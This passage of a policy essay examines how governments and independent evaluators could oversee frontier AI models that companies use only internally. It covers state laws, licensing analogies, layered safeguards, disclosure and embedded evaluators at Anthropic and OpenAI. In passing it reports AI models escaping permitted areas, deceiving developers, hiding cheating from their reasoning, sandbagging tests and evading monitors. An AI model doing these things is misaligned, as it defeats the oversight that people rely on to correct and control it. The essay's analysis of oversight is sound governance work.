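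Kwon and Casper also describe an information gap. Regulators can learn about a product on sale from complaints, press coverage and outside research, but an internal model doesn't attract these, and officials can't request documents about a system they don't know exists. Even in the EU, Kwon and Casper write, companies owe detailed model reports only when they place a model on the market, so for purely internal models the regulator mostly gets a general description of the company's safety process. This is hard to reconcile with the reading they take from Pistillo. If internal use counts as placing a model on the market, companies should owe the detailed report for internal models too.

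### What American law requires

Unlike the EU Act, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and the RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) explicitly mention internal use. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from it, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a confidential quarterly summary of those assessments. But both laws require a public report on a particular model only when the developer releases that model to third parties.

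California gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident and protects certain employees who raise concerns. New York gives them 72 hours and requires developers to register with the state, but has no equivalent protection for whistleblowers. Neither state can independently check whether a company's summary matches what happens inside the company.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that these laws and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, and that the Hugging Face attack arguably doesn't meet the definition. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack may have met some of these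 conditions, but Arnold and Llerena doubted that it met them all. They also criticised limits in some state laws on sharing what companies report about internal use, which could prevent a warning held by an Illinois state agency from reaching federal security officials who need it. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

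Federal action has focused on the release of models. The June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October analysis of the administration's licensing powers. A model with no planned release would have no such window. Lawfare also reported that the government has taken stronger measures, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from the public, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. As far as is publicly known, the companies could still use these models themselves.

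### Pathogens, chemicals and test flights

In other industries, governments already regulate some dangerous products before anyone sells them. In the United States, a laboratory can't possess or use certain pathogens, such as Ebola virus, until it registers with the health department. It must submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the Attorney General carries out a security risk assessment. A manufacturer that wants to test a new pesticide before marketing it needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency, which can refuse if the safety data are inadequate.

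Stix and colleagues use these cases to argue that AI is unusual in escaping such controls. The rules for new chemicals support this argument less well. A company that makes small quantities solely for research doesn't have to notify the agency. It must assess the health risks from the information it has and warn the people exposed. A similar rule for AI would come close to letting companies regulate themselves. To supply the chemical to a limited number of potential customers, a company must submit an application showing that the trial poses no unreasonable risk. Small quantities also have no obvious equivalent in AI, since a company can copy a model as often as its chips allow. Kwon and Casper suggest that a cap on the total computing power used to run a model could serve as a threshold, though it might not match the level of danger well.

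The pathogen comparison has a different weakness. Officials can list Ebola because they already know what it does, but a new model's worst behaviour may emerge only once staff are using it, as Mythos Preview's did. A licence that depended on a list of known hazards would therefore come too late for the models that matter most.

Experimental aircraft, which the group left to an appendix because crashes do local damage, may be a better guide. The Federal Aviation Administration can allow a new design's first flight without knowing every fault. It asks for safety information, restricts the flight to an agreed area and keeps it away from densely populated places. For an AI system, the agreed area would be a set of permissions, which the company could widen as evidence accumulated. The comparison fails if a system can get outside that area by itself, as OpenAI's models did, so the regulator would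 also have to judge whether the system could do so.

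## What should companies disclose about internal use, and to whom?

Stix and colleagues also wanted an AI system's permissions to depend on evidence of its safety, but they left most of the decisions to the company. They expected every safeguard to have gaps, so they proposed several layers, hoping that one would catch what another missed. Most restrictions would apply only when tests showed that a system had crossed a set threshold, so companies could use weaker models much as before.

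### From the first test to the emergency plan

Before employees began using a new system, the company would test it for scheming and for the ability to get around controls. The group gave scheming priority because a system that does badly on purpose can spoil every other test. Outside experts would take part under confidentiality agreements, with access to the model's written reasoning and enough time to test it properly. Evaluators haven't always had enough time before a release; some have had less than a week, others more than 20 working days. The group also proposed "coup evaluations", which would measure whether a system could and would help someone seize power, but left the method to later research.

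The test results would determine who could use the system and for what. For example, a cleared security team might get full access while the sales team got none. The same rules would cover any AI systems that use the tested system. Access would narrow as systems became more capable. The group also suggested that two people must approve a sensitive action, an idea borrowed from the handling of nuclear weapons. It suggested capping the share of critical code that a system may write on its own, and preventing employees from retraining a model on a large scale without monitoring. The limit on retraining would make it harder for an executive to give a system hidden loyalties.

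OpenAI's agents already do more work than its human researchers, and a cap on code low enough for people to check all the critical code would slow that work somewhat. A company in a close race would be tempted to loosen the cap.

An internal team of technical and governance staff would run the tests, apply the restrictions and report to an independent board. The board would decide whether anyone could use the system, and would write the rules for its use. It could review usage every day, audit permissions after a near miss and ask for updates as the system changed. These checks would help with systems that companies keep training after the first assessment. The board's members could be outside experts or, once a system mattered to national security, government officials.

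The board would also decide whom to inform. The group favoured targeted transparency, which means sharing safety information only with chosen recipients. Employees with access would get a system card and the usage rules, because someone who uses a model for one job may not know what else it can do. Government agencies would get those documents and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and in high-stakes cases they could "vet and veto certain decisions". In return, the government might offer secure energy supplies, protection for data centres or faster permits.

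Companies would also write emergency plans with governments, in case the other layers failed. The group tied these plans to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, which the company would prepare before internal deployment. A plan could settle in advance who may shut down a data centre and which officials to call.

The public would learn much less. The group would have companies disclose their thresholds and commitments, who sits on their boards and how oversight works, but saw "good reasons to provide minimal or only high-level information" about the systems themselves, partly to avoid fuelling a race.

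### Can the company overrule its own board?

The authors concede in footnote 75 that a company that appoints a board can often replace it. Their example is OpenAI's former board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within a week, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

The other layers share this weakness, because the company also picks the internal team and writes its own safety policy. Pressure to use a new model quickly would affect all of them at once, so they are less independent than they look. The 2025 report's best answer is its alternative, a board of government officials, whom a company can't dismiss. A private board could also have a duty to tell an agency whenever the company overrules it, which would at least make it hard for the company to overrule the board quietly. But the company writes the document that sets out the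 board's powers, so a law or a contract would have to protect that duty.

Relying on government has its own risk. If one agency learns what the system can do, gains a veto over its use and supplies its electricity, the small group that could attempt a coup may come to include officials who command armed force. The agency would also have a stake in the project it had to check. But officials answer to courts, legislatures and voters in a way that executives don't, and a government that knows nothing can't defend itself against a company. These are good reasons to inform the government, but more than one part of it should get the information. Sending the same report to an agency and a legislative committee would take little extra work and would make the information harder to monopolise.

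A detailed public account of how a company trained its model would save competitors work, and competitors who learned they were far behind might skip safety tests to catch up. But the public can learn whether a safety claim holds without seeing all the evidence for it. Apollo Research has proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine a model's training data, reward signals and intermediate versions, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The outsiders could study all this in confidence and publish only their conclusions, which would tell competitors little.

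The worry that disclosure might fuel a race is also weaker than it was in 2025, because companies now advertise their leads, as OpenAI did with Astra. Rivals would learn far less about how to catch up from evidence about safeguards than from those announcements.

### What should a disclosure contain?

In a paper for ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, Charnock and colleagues found that companies had little guidance on what to report about internal use. They sort the key information into four categories, which are capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each category, they weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks and consider how to reduce those risks. Companies could use the framework for public documents such as system cards and for the private reports that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice call for. This makes the choice between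 public and private disclosure less stark than it was in 2025, since a company could publish a summary and give a regulator the details.

Governance is probably the easiest category to make public. Saying who can stop an internal deployment gives competitors almost nothing, and it would help outsiders judge whether a board has real power. Usage figures would show how much a company depends on its agents, though they might also reveal something about its research plans. Test scores would show how far the internal model is ahead of the public one, but thieves could also learn from them that the internal model is worth stealing.

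Safeguards are harder to disclose, because nobody can properly judge a monitoring system without knowing how it works, but a full description could help an attacker, or a later model trained on that description, get past it. A company could publish how often its monitor catches deliberately planted misbehaviour and share the other details only with a regulator. The public would still have to trust the company's figure unless an outsider had checked it.

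### Evaluators inside the company

In a footnote to the 2025 report, Stix and colleagues mentioned resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants as one way to review a company's records. In September 2026, leaders of the top AI companies committed to a similar arrangement, in which outside assessors called embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Testing the model alone also misses many risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

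These are strong arguments against relying on pre-release tests, but they don't show that embedded evaluators would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff had far more access than outsiders and didn't prevent it. Outsiders have less reason to play down a problem, but only if the company can't easily punish or silence them.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also led by Charnock and published in September by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the design in more detail. GovAI wants companies to start now with three subjects: how they monitor internal agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models are aligned. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed published reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. GovAI also argues that embedding allows deeper access under stronger security, which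 partly answers the worry about rivals. Much can change in a quarter at a company whose research has doubled its pace, so the ability to raise concerns between reports may matter more than the reports themselves.

### METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to resident bank examiners. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, which can still remove a lot, as they did from METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

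OpenAI followed in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Apollo plans to have six staff work inside OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They want to know whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal deployment, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning.

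These four areas match four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently, according to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). One claim is that models never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Finding no attempts supports this only if a model's reasoning is a reliable guide to its plans, so the claim about detection matters a great deal. OpenAI's earlier experiment, in which a model learned to keep its cheating out of its reasoning, gives reason to doubt that the reasoning is reliable.

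Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms between Apollo and OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask for a delay. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency". Readers might therefore get a conclusion with a note that the evidence was redacted, which is better than no report but doesn't let them check the conclusion.

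Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees may also say less. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI had fired the three safety researchers the week before. Mikita Balesni co-authored the 2025 report and was a founding member of Apollo. The letter gives one side of a dispute, but evaluators do rely on staff to tell them where to look, which is a real weakness if staff are afraid to speak.

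The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are even tighter. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that are only used internally, so the public report can't cover the models most relevant to internal deployment. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings, an arrangement similar to the 2025 proposal, in which a board sees details withheld from the public.

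### Does Apollo have enough access?

On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's voluntary pilot but thought it fell short of that promise, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. By early December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, was also complaining that OpenAI was treating the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

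OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI intended to give and said that discussions were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and records for the first stage, which gives it wide discretion over what to share. But the pilot lasts only four months, so if access is narrow at first, it could stay narrow for much of the pilot.

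Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote in a memo quoted in Faisal's article that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". That is true if Apollo finds no problems, because evidence from part of one model's training can't establish that OpenAI's models never subvert their developers. But if Apollo found that this part of the training rewarded subversion, even though its access was limited, OpenAI could no longer say that it hadn't encouraged subversion in that model.

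Timing limits the value of either result. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day interval before it can use newly trained frontier models for research. That allows time for the testing that Stix and colleagues wanted before internal use, and is much longer than the 24 hours Anthropic gave Mythos Preview. But an evaluator who starts after training and needs four months can't inform a decision due in two weeks, which is where GovAI's case for continuous assessment is strongest.

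### Apollo's interest in the answer

Apollo recommends that companies bring in outside evaluators, and it does this work itself. It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Its pay can't depend on what it finds, and it doesn't accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company don't take part in evaluating it. Under this general policy, Apollo would normally expect OpenAI to pay for the pilot.

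These rules make it harder for a company to buy a favourable finding, but evaluators still face pressure to keep a client. Apollo has worked with OpenAI several times and needs its permission to study unreleased models. Meinke's public complaint is some evidence that Apollo will risk the relationship, although Apollo would also get more work from wider access. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, which removes the financial pressure, but it needs OpenAI's permission as much as Apollo does. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work. Evaluators would be more independent if a common fund paid them and someone other than the company chose them.

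Apollo's interest is a reason to look closely at how its position has changed, though it doesn't make its arguments wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called public third-party assessments "urgently needed". Stix and colleagues had already suggested bringing in outside experts but wanted only an outline for the public, so the main change is that the experts' conclusions would now be public. The evidence could still stay private, and governments could still receive more detail. The 2026 posts set out Apollo's position as an organisation and don't establish that Pistillo has changed his mind.

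The newer position better addresses the danger of concentrated power, because no single agency would control what people know about a system's safety. It also gives companies a reason to act on a finding, since customers and legislators can ask what they did about it. But if evaluators have to accept the publication terms that Transluce did, neither benefit applies to models that are never sold.
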